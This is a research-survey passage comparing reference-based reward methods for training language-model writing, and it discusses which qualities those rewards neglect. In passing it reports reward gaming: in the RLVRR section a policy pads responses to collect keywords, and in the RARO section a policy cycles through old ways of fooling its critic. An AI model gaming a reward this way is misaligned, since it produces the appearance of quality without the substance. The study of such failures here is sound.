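To improve the prose itself, a trainer has to score the finished response. Four methods score it against existing good writing, each relying less than the last on a reference text that answers the same prompt. BLEUBERI compares every word of the response with the reference. RLVRR keeps about 15% of the reference's words and adds checks on form. RARO trains a critic that compares the response with the reference, without labels showing which is which. RL-XAR replaces the reference with criteria learned from a collection of expert texts.

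### Counting shared phrases

BLEU is a score from machine translation that counts how many of a response's words and short phrases also occur in a reference. Let $p_n$ be the share of the response's $n$-word sequences that the reference contains, $c$ the length of the response and $r$ the length of the reference. With the usual equal weights,

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

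A repeated phrase counts only as often as it appears in the reference.

If the reference is "The museum opens at nine on weekdays and closes at five" and a response changes "nine" to "ten", the response still matches 10 of 11 words, 8 of 10 word pairs, 6 of 9 triples and 4 of 8 four-word sequences. Its BLEU is 0.70 even though the opening time is wrong. "Visitors can come in from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday" gives the right hours but shares no words with the reference, so it scores zero, or slightly above zero with the smoothing used in practice. The factor BP penalizes short responses. Every word sequence in "The museum opens at nine" appears in the reference, but BP reduces its score to 0.30.

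Because of failures like these, researchers long considered BLEU unsuitable for open-ended text. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that BLEU agrees with people's preferences surprisingly well. The paper took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses, and checked how often users preferred the response with the higher BLEU score. Language models wrote the references.

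| Rule for picking the better response | Agreement with users (%) |
|---|---|
| Longer response | 65.1 |
| BLEU, one reference from a 0.5B model | 60.9 |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2 |
| Reward model, 8B | 76.7 |
| Reward model, 27B | 77.6 |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model. Agreement was over 72% with a single reference from a strong model, unless the reference was much longer than the responses. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro were 4.5 times as long, and agreement fell to 69.5%.

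BLEU probably does well because most real pairs of responses differ in more obvious ways than the museum sentences. In one example, the task was to give the world's population in 2000 in Ukrainian and English. The response with the higher BLEU score matched the reference in labelling both languages and giving the correct figure, 6.1 billion. Rambling also lowers the score, because extra words that aren't in the reference reduce the share that match. BLEU scores agreed poorly with users' judgments on mathematics and reasoning, where equivalent expressions can look very different.

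### Training on BLEU

BLEUBERI uses BLEU as the reward in GRPO. From a pool of 50,000 instructions, most of them related to writing, Chang and colleagues selected the 5,000 hardest, meaning those on which the untrained model's responses had the lowest BLEU. In a smaller test with 1,000 instructions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 on four benchmarks after training on the hardest instructions, 40.7 with random ones and 33.4 with the easiest, slightly worse than with no training. A very low BLEU may often mean that the model failed to follow the instruction, and rewarding word overlap is a good way to fix that.

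The table gives the main results on the same benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| BLEUBERI | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, same number of steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Official instruct model | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

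The Llama model had some SFT before all of these runs. BLEUBERI came close to training with a reward model, and random rewards gave no real benefit, so the gain comes from the references. But SFT on the same references did as well or better when run for the same number of steps, and it needs no rollouts. These results are much better evidence that BLEU can replace a reward model than that it can replace SFT.

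On the creative part of one benchmark, the 7B model scored 66.7 when trained with BLEUBERI and 67.2 when trained with the reward model, so matching a single reference did no obvious harm there. In an automatic test of factual claims, the BLEUBERI model scored higher than both the reward-model and SFT versions on two of three question sets. However, making the model reason before responding lowered its scores, so BLEUBERI's gains are not evidence of better reasoning.

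Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which method had produced them. One rated BLEUBERI's response at least as good as the reward model's in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These percentages make BLEUBERI look better than it did because they count ties in its favour. Both annotators had a clear preference in only 63 pairs, so at least 57 of the 240 judgements were ties. The reward model's responses won 96 judgements outright and BLEUBERI's won at most 87, which is still close.

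### Extracting the important words

BLEU gives "nine" no more weight than "the". Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, try to fix this with RLVRR, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards. Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that a response should cover and extracts keywords for each from the reference. During training, a program finds these keywords in the reference and in the response, keeping their order and any repetitions. With $K_z^m$ and $K_y^m$ for the two keyword sequences on point $m$, the content reward is

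$$r_c = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)}{\max(|K_z^m|, |K_y^m|)}$$

LCS is the length of the longest shared sequence, found as in ROUGE-L but among keywords only.

Suppose the museum sentence has one key point, with the keywords "nine", "weekdays" and "five". The response "On weekdays you can visit between nine and five" contains all three keywords, but only two are in the original order, so it scores 0.67. Its BLEU score would be close to zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. But the response that says "ten" also scores 0.67, since it has the other two keywords in order. The response with "9 a.m." still scores zero unless the keywords allow for numerals.

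The other half of the reward covers style. GPT-4o-mini writes short Python functions that check measurable features of the reference, such as its length and formatting, and assigns each a weight. Each prompt has three references, and the program uses the best match for each key point.

The table gives averages over five instruction-following benchmarks. Training used 10,000 prompts except where stated.

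| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| SFT | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Average token probability (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| SFT, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR beats SFT trained on ten times as much data by only 0.6 and 1.3 points, although the abstract says it does so "substantially". Its lead over SFT with the same number of prompts is larger, at 4.4 and 3.5 points. BLEU did worse than SFT here, perhaps partly because the prompts were a random sample rather than the hardest ones.

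The choice and ordering of the keywords both matter. The 3B model averaged 27.0 when randomly chosen words replaced the extracted ones. When the reward counted only the share of keywords present, the average fell to 17.8, because the policy padded its responses to include more of them. The model scored slightly higher, 18.1, with no content reward. Five responses to the same prompt overlapped about as much after RLVRR as after training with a reward model, so the policy did not seem to settle on a single wording.

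RLVRR also depends on the model that prepares the data. When Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4o-mini, the 3B model's average fell from 31.1 to 28.9. The average with SFT fell by about as much, from 26.7 to 24.8, so most of the loss probably came from weaker references. However, Jiang and colleagues changed the references and the extracted checks together, so the test can't separate their effects. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini also wrote the training responses, so the results don't show how well the checks would work on an essay or story by a skilled human writer.

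### A critic that tries to spot the expert

RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization) has no fixed formula for similarity. In Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, one language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it sees the question with the policy's answer and an expert's answer, reasons about them, and either picks the better one or declares a tie. Training rewards the critic for picking the expert and the policy for being picked instead:

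| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The tie values are the ones used for the mathematics tasks. With these values, the critic should pick an answer only when it is more than 55% sure. If the policy reproduces the expert's answer exactly, the best verdict is a tie, and the policy earns 0.6.

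The idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make the expert's behaviour close to optimal. Let $r_\phi(a, q)$ be the learned reward for answer $a$ to question $q$. Up to a constant, training changes it in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a, q)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a, q)\big]$$

This raises the reward for the kinds of answer that experts give and lowers it for the kinds that the policy gives. The two terms cancel once the policy's answers have the same distribution as the experts' answers, so no single answer has to match its own reference. This is the main difference from BLEUBERI and RLVRR, which don't reward a response for being the kind of answer an expert might have written.

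The derivation assumes a critic that judges one answer at a time, but this made the rewards too noisy. Comparing pairs of answers made training more stable. Cai and colleagues found that a critic without reasoning labelled every pair a tie, so the policy learned nothing from it. Half of the critic's examples come from earlier in training, because otherwise the policy could cycle through earlier ways of fooling the critic that it no longer detected. On mathematics problems, a 1.5B model trained with the full method reached 41.3% accuracy. Removing any one of the pairwise comparison, the tie option, the critic's reasoning, the old examples or the use of one model for both roles lowered this to between 35.4% and 39.4%.

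The experiments tested RARO on Countdown (a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24), general mathematics problems from DeepMath, and poetry. The expert poems came from a corpus of about 40,000, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each. GPT-5 also graded the results, scoring each test poem out of 100 and comparing it with the original.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B (%) | DeepMath, 7B (%) | Poetry score, 7B | Wins against original poem, 7B (%) |
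|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 54.0 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 65.4 | 5.9 |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 77.3 | 25.0 |
| Checked answers | 57.7 | 66.2 | – | – |

RARO nearly matched training with checked answers on Countdown and recovered about 60% of the benefit on DeepMath. On poetry, it far outperformed SFT. The likelihood baseline was at a disadvantage on poetry because one of its two versions gave the same reward to every thought that left the expert answer's log-probability below −10, as almost any poem's would be.

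The poetry result has two weaknesses. No people judged the poems, and training was less stable than on mathematics, with both roles' rewards rising and falling. The critic's reward for a tie on poetry was 0.5, which may have contributed to the instability because calling a tie never earned more on average than guessing.

It is also unclear what RARO's critic learned to recognize. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a critic trained only to separate expert text from model text tends to learn style instead of quality. They train their own critic to judge reasoning, labeling the policy's reasoning as good when it reaches the expert's answer and expert reasoning as bad after they insert errors into it. With the best of three versions for each case, this method beat SFT in seven of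 nine combinations of model and dataset. But it requires final answers that a program can compare, and poems don't have any. RARO's critic might reward better imagery, or it might reward habits of punctuation and layout that happen to distinguish published poems from the policy's.

### Criteria learned from expert writing

RL-XAR (reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics) turns the body of work into written criteria. *Aligning Autoresearch* first shows why ordinary judge models are unsuitable. GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.8 wrote replacements for sections removed from well-written academic papers, and judge models preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. When the judges used rubrics that a model had generated for each paper, the replacement scored higher every time. Training on such scores would push a policy away from expert writing.

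RL-XAR therefore improves the rubrics before it trains the policy. It starts with a general prompt that tells a model how to write a rubric, then repeats three steps:

1. A model writes a rubric for each example from the surrounding text, without seeing the missing passage.
2. A judge model uses the rubric to score the expert's passage and a model's attempt.
3. Another model looks at the difference in scores and the worst failures, and rewrites the general prompt to favour the expert more.

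In a first trial on 32 examples from eight papers, the expert's average lead on other papers rose from −4.2 points to +2.8. The early rubrics listed facts from the paper, which rewarded sections that summarized everything, while the later ones rewarded writers for leaving out material that belonged in other sections. The expert's lead over GPT-5.6 was larger for well-written papers (1.39) than for poorly written ones (0.37), which suggests that the rubrics measure more than whether a human wrote the text.

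Training the policy doesn't require a reference once the general prompt is ready. For papers, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B in two rounds, developing new rubrics against the latest model each time, and kept a third set for testing. Scores are relative to the human text, which counts as 10.

| Model | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
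| Trained on the first rubrics | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Trained on the first and second | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus, for comparison | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

The first round of training raised the score only on the rubrics it used. The second round produced a real gain on the third set, from 8.4 to 9.6. The paper ranks the trained model above Claude 5.5 Opus because it ranks by the lowest of the three scores, but the two models tied on the only rubrics that neither had trained on.

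This matters for the story results, which come from a single round and a test with the same kind of rubrics, so the rise from 2.8 to 8.2 probably overstates the improvement. The researchers' own blind comparisons are more convincing. Besides the 19 to 1 result on stories, they preferred the trained model to the original by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers. On Wikipedia sections, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 reached 8.9. The researchers attribute the small gain to a weak judge. Another possible reason is that the model had only a title and a heading to work from, and a rubric can't supply facts the model doesn't know.

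The training also changed the prose in ways the rubrics did not capture. The average sentence in the stories grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human text. Adding a program that compared 12 such features with the author's passage brought the average down to 20 without lowering the rubric score. With this change, the reward uses the reference text again, but only to compare measurable features of style.

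### An excellent answer that differs from the reference

Suppose the prompt asks for the opening paragraph of a story about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work. In the reference, the keeper polishes the lens, signs the logbook and waits for the engineers who will automate the light. One rollout opens with the keeper's daughter on the mainland, counting the seconds between flashes and noticing that one is late. Assume this rollout is at least as good as the reference. A second rollout is a dull paragraph about a keeper who polishes the lens and signs the logbook.

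| Method | Likely reward for the daughter's story | Which rollout it favours |
|---|---|---|
| BLEUBERI | Close to zero | The dull one |
| RLVRR | At most about half, for length and format | The dull one |
| RARO | High if the critic takes it for the expert's | Probably the daughter's story, with a good critic |
| RL-XAR | High if it fits the learned criteria | Probably the daughter's story, with a good judge |

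RL-XAR is the most likely to reward the better paragraph, because its rubric comes from the prompt and so is unlikely to mention a lens or a logbook. RARO's critic is given the reference, but it judges which paragraph reads like an expert's rather than whether the two tell the same story.

Both methods could still mark down excellent writing that is unlike anything in the collection. RL-XAR used public-domain novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners to develop its story rubrics, so a fine paragraph might lose points for its very contemporary style.

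The methods rank differently when the error is in the museum's opening hours. BLEU and RLVRR's content score both fall by about a third when a copy of the reference says "ten" instead of "nine". RARO's critic would receive two different times but might not be able to identify the correct one. A judge applying an RL-XAR rubric would have no basis for penalizing "ten" unless the prompt included the correct hours or the judge already had that information.

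## Which properties of a good response prediction does not reward

Rewarding prediction should improve a model's writing if the hidden text is good of its kind, thoughts that make it more probable capture what makes it good, and a model that learns to write such thoughts produces better work of its own. All three conditions nearly hold for a textbook calculation. For most other writing they hold only in part, and a response can be false or far too long without losing any reward.

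### Whether the hidden text is good

Published books are the most favorable source of prediction targets, because editors chose and improved them, and a model that writes worse than their authors can learn from almost any page. In Gurung and Lapata's study, readers almost always preferred the real chapter of a novel to a generated one.

Ordinary web pages are weaker targets because some of them contain false claims. A target only has to be better than what the policy would have written, so these pages can still help train a weak policy, but fewer of them meet that standard as the policy improves. In Self-Improving Pretraining, the judge model rated the policy's own continuation above the original more and more often. If the judge was right, a reward for matching the original would by then have been making the policy worse.

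Filtering the source text for quality helps, but it selects whole documents, while the reward applies to every token in them. A well-argued essay may still contain a wrong date and some careless sentences, and the policy gets as much reward for predicting those as for predicting the argument.

### Whether helpful thoughts capture what makes a text good

In the school problem about palpigrades, the policy could predict the next sentence only by doing the arithmetic that makes the sentence correct. For looser kinds of writing, the case for prediction rests on averages. An author's choices are partly accidental, but the accidents differ from text to text, while most good texts are relevant and coherent. A habit of thought that raises the probability the policy assigns to thousands of texts should therefore have more to do with coherence than with accidents.

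But averages also preserve everything else that texts have in common, including stock phrases and popular opinions. Very predictable text can also be very bad, a problem that *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) calls the likelihood trap. In that study, 146 crowdworkers rated 100 sentences whose log-probabilities under GPT-2 varied widely. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell.

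One of their prompts is about a company whose phone menu steers callers towards email. The perplexities are calculated assuming 30 tokens per continuation, the length used in their main experiment.

| Continuation | Log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of broken names and letters | −229 | about 2,070 |
| A sensible next sentence | −86 | 17.6 |
| The prompt again, almost word for word | −23 | 2.2 |

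The most probable text can be odd for the same reason that the most probable series of coin tosses can be. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a log-probability of −51. Each sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a log-probability of only −67, but there are so many of these sequences that a real series of tosses will nearly always have close to 60 heads. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose that good text, similarly, should contain about as much information (negative log-probability) as text usually does, and that much less is as undesirable as much more. Their evidence, from ratings of human and machine text, was preliminary.

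Newer studies report similar results. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) uses 300 human ratings on a five-point scale. Text from beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, averaged 2.00, the lowest of any method, and human text averaged 3.26. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) describes text becoming repetitive when the choice of words is too narrow and nonsensical when it is too wide.

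Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the start of professionally written stories, including some from *The New Yorker*, and compared the author's next sentence with the model's. The author's sentence typically had two to four times as much negative log-probability under the same model. Some of this gap is built into the comparison, because a model usually assigns higher probability to its own samples than to other people's text. But a gap also appeared on measures that subtract how probable each sentence is without the story so far. More surprising text also tended to get higher quality scores, up to a point, although the correlations were very small.

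Probability is a better guide to quality when a task, such as grammar correction, leaves little room for choice. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) reports that a score based on GPT-2's perplexity agreed with human ratings of grammar corrections better than older scores that compare the correction with a reference.

For questions with definite answers, *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) tested a rule that accepts an answer if its log-probability is above a threshold. The rule became more accurate as the threshold rose to −2.5 and less accurate once it passed −1.0. The paper concludes that probability is more useful as a filter for bad answers than as a target to maximize. That may be right, but a very high threshold rejects nearly all answers, including correct ones, so the rule would become less accurate even if the most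 probable answers were the best.

Zhang and colleagues varied the text and found that the most probable text was poor. This likelihood trap is less of a problem for likelihood rewards, because they keep the text fixed and vary the thought. If a thought raises the log-probability of the sensible sentence about the phone menu from −86 to −80, the policy has learned something about what a person would write there. The trap does apply to exact match, which favours the policy's own most probable guess.

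Fewer than 0.5% of Zhang and colleagues' ordinary samples had log-probabilities above the cutoff, so a model that samples normally will seldom write text above it. But a training method that concentrates probability on a few outputs could make such text common.

The trap does refute the general idea that more probable writing is better. It does not settle whether a thought that makes good writing more probable is itself good. The best direct evidence on that question is the weak positive correlation between the reward for a chapter plan and readers' judgements of the resulting chapter.

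### Whether better prediction leads to better work

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) makes the strongest case for a link between prediction and ability. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), Pachocki's post gives the log-perplexity per token of 13 OpenAI models before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured it on held-out text from its own code.

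According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to a perplexity of about 2.5 for GPT-4 and 2.1 for the later model, where perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. So a small improvement in average prediction can accompany a very large improvement in ability. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, reports another observation by Pachocki, that chain-of-thought reasoning became productive at about GPT-4's level.

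Open models show the same link. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov predicted the scores of 19 reasoning models on a capabilities index from the log-perplexity of the base model and the release date. Together these explained 90% of the variation. The choice of text made little difference, so the link is not specific to code.

But ability also rises without better prediction. In Ivanov's data, models with the same perplexity gained 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate for the best open models. Anthropic found even sharper examples, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists:

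| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best predictor of the four, but o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason, are more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost equal loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and credits most of the progress between them to later training and reasoning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, suggests that pre-training gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model use it.

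All this evidence compares whole models, and the better models had more compute, more data or better designs. It shows that training which improves prediction across a huge corpus tends to produce a more capable model. Rewarding thoughts for improving prediction is a much smaller change, which affects only what an already trained model writes before it predicts, usually over a few hundred thousand tokens or fewer. A capable model might therefore predict well without its ability coming from thoughts that predict well.

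According to overfeed.news' summary, OpenAI said that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, which could count against these methods. If the claim is about thinking before each token, it conflicts with the results for RPT and Quiet-STaR, in which trained thoughts improved predictions, mainly of hard tokens. But it may only mean that learning to reason leaves the base model's perplexity unchanged.

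The experiments on prediction rewards themselves are better evidence. RLP kept part of its lead after further training, and readers preferred chapters written from trained plans to chapters written without a plan. These results give the premise some support, but they can't show which qualities of the work improved and which the reward did not change.

### The difference between ignoring a property and damaging it

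A reward can ignore a property without making it worse. Consider a simplified form of reinforcement learning that multiplies the probability of each rollout by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ is the size of the update. For a small update, the average of any property $Q$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[Q]}{d\eta} = \mathrm{Cov}(r, Q)$$

Suppose the policy is equally likely to write any of four responses, two of which earn a reward of 1 and two of which earn 0. If one response in each pair is true, the covariance between reward and truth is zero, and training doesn't change how truthful the policy is. If both high-scoring responses are false and the other two are true, the covariance is −0.25, and the policy becomes less truthful.

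Real training is more complicated, because updating one response also changes others. But we can use the formula to test any property by checking which of two responses that differ only in that property scores higher.

### Truth when the source is wrong

Suppose a web page repeats the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the trainer hides the word "arthritis". If the model predicts the word without thinking first, it assigns a probability of 0.6. A thought that reviews the medical evidence and finds no link lowers this to 0.2, for an information gain of −1.10. A thought that accepts the myth raises it to 0.9, for a gain of +0.41. Training on this page therefore favours the false reasoning and makes the model less truthful.

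A third thought could be that the claim is a myth and the page is probably repeating it. This would also raise the probability to 0.9. Prediction therefore doesn't force a model to lose track of what is true, but it rewards this thought no more than one that simply accepts the claim.

*TruthfulQA*, a 2021 test by Lin, Hilton and Evans, made the problem well known. It has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model at the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. The researchers called the errors imitative falsehoods, false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text.

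Those models had little or no training beyond next-token prediction, so the result is mainly of historical interest. More next-token training also doesn't always reduce truthfulness. In the Self-Improving Pretraining experiments, further next-token training on web text slightly raised the factuality score, though the model was small and the web pages may have been more accurate than its own writing.

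Every kind of target can reward a false statement when the source text is wrong. A judge model that checks for matching meaning, for example, will accept a faithful paraphrase of a false sentence. Choosing more reliable texts would fix much of this problem, but those texts would still contain errors that experts share and claims that have become outdated.

Even when the source is correct, a false response may not score badly. One response that gave the wrong opening time for a museum lost less than a third of its BLEU score. Better source texts wouldn't fix this, because the fault is in the scoring. A model's confidence in its own text doesn't help either. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can generate false statements with low perplexity.

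### Fit to the person asking

Prediction rewards matching the reference answer, even when that answer doesn't suit the person asking. For example, a ten-year-old and an economics student might both ask what inflation is, with a reference answer taken from a university textbook. If the child mentions their age, a good thought would plan a simple explanation, perhaps about the price of sweets. That plan makes the textbook's wording less probable, so it gets a lower reward than a plan to define a price index. If the prompts don't say who is asking, the reward can't favour either explanation for suiting that person.

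Documents are the worst targets for teaching a model to adapt to its reader, because they usually have no particular reader. Question-and-answer data is a little better, but it tends to contain only one answer per question. Transcripts of good tutoring would partly fix this, since the tutor's replies depend on what the pupil has said. They would still leave out things the tutor knew but nobody wrote down, such as how confused the pupil looked.

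Another remedy is to change the target. NOVER's stories for autistic children improved when the hidden text was a list of criteria instead of a reference story, presumably because the criteria described what these children need more directly than any one story could.

### Equally good alternatives

The objection that many continuations are valid applies fully to naming a new bakery. There might be a hundred good names, but the data will usually contain only one, and a good name that differs from it can score no higher than a bad one.

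Variety poses a further problem because it is a property of a set of responses, and nearly all these rewards score each response separately. Eight copies of the same good name would get the same reward as eight different ones. Exact match reduces variety by favouring the most common choice. Log-probability preserves the model's uncertainty between names, and DARL adds a small bonus for answers near the reference, but the bonus does not depend on their meaning.

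A difference in wording can matter very little. As an extreme example, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity because it never writes the letter Z. A log-probability reward would likewise penalize it infinitely on any target containing a Z, however good its thoughts were.

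Choosing better reference texts doesn't help, because even the best bakery name is only one of many good ones. Using several references per prompt helps somewhat. RLVRR uses three, and VeriFree improved slightly when the researchers added other correct forms of each answer.

### Quality above the reference

Prediction does not reward elegance. Suppose a reference proof takes two pages and the policy finds a correct proof of five lines. If the target is the full text, the better, shorter proof earns less reward because it shares few words with the reference, and the reasoning that led to it makes the reference text less probable. If the target is only the final answer, both proofs earn the same reward.

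A reward based on similarity to a reference text can't favor a response for being better than the reference. Better reference texts raise this limit but don't remove it. A reward that compares responses with one another, like the quality judge in Self-Improving Pretraining, avoids the limit but depends on a subjective judgment of quality.

Prediction can still produce a model that outperforms the people it learns from. Suppose 70% of published solutions to a type of problem are correct and the wrong answers are scattered. Under exact match, a model does best by always giving the most common answer, so it is right every time, while the average author is right only 70% of the time. The same preference for the most common answer narrows a model's fiction, but it is useful here because the solutions differ through error rather than taste.

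### Originality

An author describes the silence in an expensive hotel as "upholstered". Suppose the model gives this word a probability of 0.0001, and a thought about thick carpets and heavy curtains raises it to 0.001. The log-probability rises by 2.3, as much as if an ordinary word had gone from 0.1 to 1. But the average token probability over a 100-token passage rises by only 0.000009, so a reward based on that average would barely change.

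Log-probability therefore rewards a policy for anticipating an original choice that someone else made. If the policy writes its own story and finds an equally fresh word, no text in the data makes that word score well, and a reference with different wording may make it score badly. Better texts would give the policy more good examples to anticipate, but they still wouldn't reward it for inventing something itself.

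Rewarding surprise directly does not solve the problem, because a random word can be surprising without being good, and plain words can be original in the right place. Rewarding text for not sounding like a model may not help either. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found no significant link between a passage's score on an AI-text detector and whether readers judged its expressions creative.

It isn't clear that prediction rewards make models less original. Sui found that instruction-tuned and reasoning models were further from human authors than their base models were, but those models had gone through ordinary post-training, which mostly uses rewards other than prediction. Raising the log-probability of human fiction might even narrow the gap, because it trains the model to give authors' unusual choices more probability. Rewarding exact matches would probably widen it.

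### Brevity

If the first 40 words of a 300-word reference answer the question completely, a response of just those words would be better than the reference. Yet its BLEU score would be only 0.0015, because every phrase matches but the length penalty is $e^{1-300/40}$. Training on such references makes responses longer. Brevity is one of the easier properties to fix, since choosing concise references would solve this problem almost entirely.

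Likelihood rewards usually don't penalize a rambling answer, because they score the reference after the policy's thought and don't measure the length of the policy's own answer. Using better texts doesn't change that. RLPT's prefix rule has the opposite problem, since it can give full marks to a prediction that covers only the start of the real text.

Outputs got longer in some experiments. With Direct Reasoning Optimization, the combined length of thoughts and answers on paragraph revision about doubled. Much of the added text may have been useful reasoning, but the researchers' tests don't separate it from padding. Human preferences are also an unreliable check, because Chatbot Arena users tended to choose the longer response.

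### Safety

If someone on a forum asks for help with a bully and the real reply recommends violent revenge, a policy gets a high reward for predicting that reply well and none for suggesting talking to a teacher. This happens whether the reward comes from exact matching, likelihood or a judge that compares meanings.

In the Self-Improving Pretraining experiments, further next-token training on deliberately unsafe web text made the model only slightly less safe. That was ordinary training, though, and rewarding a model for reasoning towards unsafe text might have a different effect.

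Removing unsafe pages would stop the policy from learning to imitate them, but it wouldn't teach the policy to decline a dangerous request, because articles and novels rarely show somebody doing this well. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to be helpful, honest and harmless through reinforcement learning after pretraining, and that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this later stage. Two models could therefore predict text equally well and behave very differently when someone asks for help making a weapon.

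### Honesty about uncertainty

Suppose a policy is asked when a bridge opened, and its knowledge makes 1848 60% likely and 1849 40% likely. Under exact match, "1848" gets an average reward of 0.6 and "I'm not sure" gets zero, so the policy learns to guess. Meta's measurements on mathematics fit this, since Qwen gave correct answers a much higher perplexity after exact-match training than after log-probability training.

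The log score does reward honest uncertainty, at least in the thought, because weighing both years there scores better on average than treating 1848 as settled. A prediction reward handles this property better than the others discussed here.

The benefit may not extend to what the model tells people. Whoever wrote the reference probably looked the date up and wrote "The bridge opened in 1848" without hedging. If the policy has to match that sentence, "probably 1848" scores a little lower than a flat statement, so the policy learns to sound as certain as the writer even when it has less evidence.

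Better texts could make the policy more overconfident, because authors who know more hedge less, which widens the gap between their confidence and what the policy can justify. A fix would have to depend on the policy, for example by replacing a reference with an admission of ignorance whenever the policy's repeated attempts disagree.

### What the published tests cover

Researchers have measured very few of these properties. The tests for RPT, RLPT, RLP, VeriFree and CER are mostly mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. These measure whether a model answers settled questions correctly, which is part of truth, but they barely measure whether it suits its answer to the reader or stops at the right point.

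The experiments that test writing usually have a judge model combine many properties into one score, as with OPERA, BLEUBERI and RARO. Gurung and Lapata instead asked people to judge creativity separately from plot and language, though with only 20 judgements per comparison. Chang and colleagues checked factual claims after training on BLEU and found no sign that they were less accurate than after other kinds of training. Tan and colleagues tested both safety and factuality, but for a method whose rewards come from a judge.

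Researchers have sometimes found side effects when they looked for them. Exact-match training on narrative prose lowered two models' scores on reasoning tests, and rewarding safety alone lowered factuality. The second result involved a judge instead of a prediction target, but it shows how a property can decline when the reward leaves it out. For most of the other properties, nobody has reported a before-and-after comparison, which would need only the existing models and tests of calibration, truthfulness and response length.

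## How prediction rewards can be gamed

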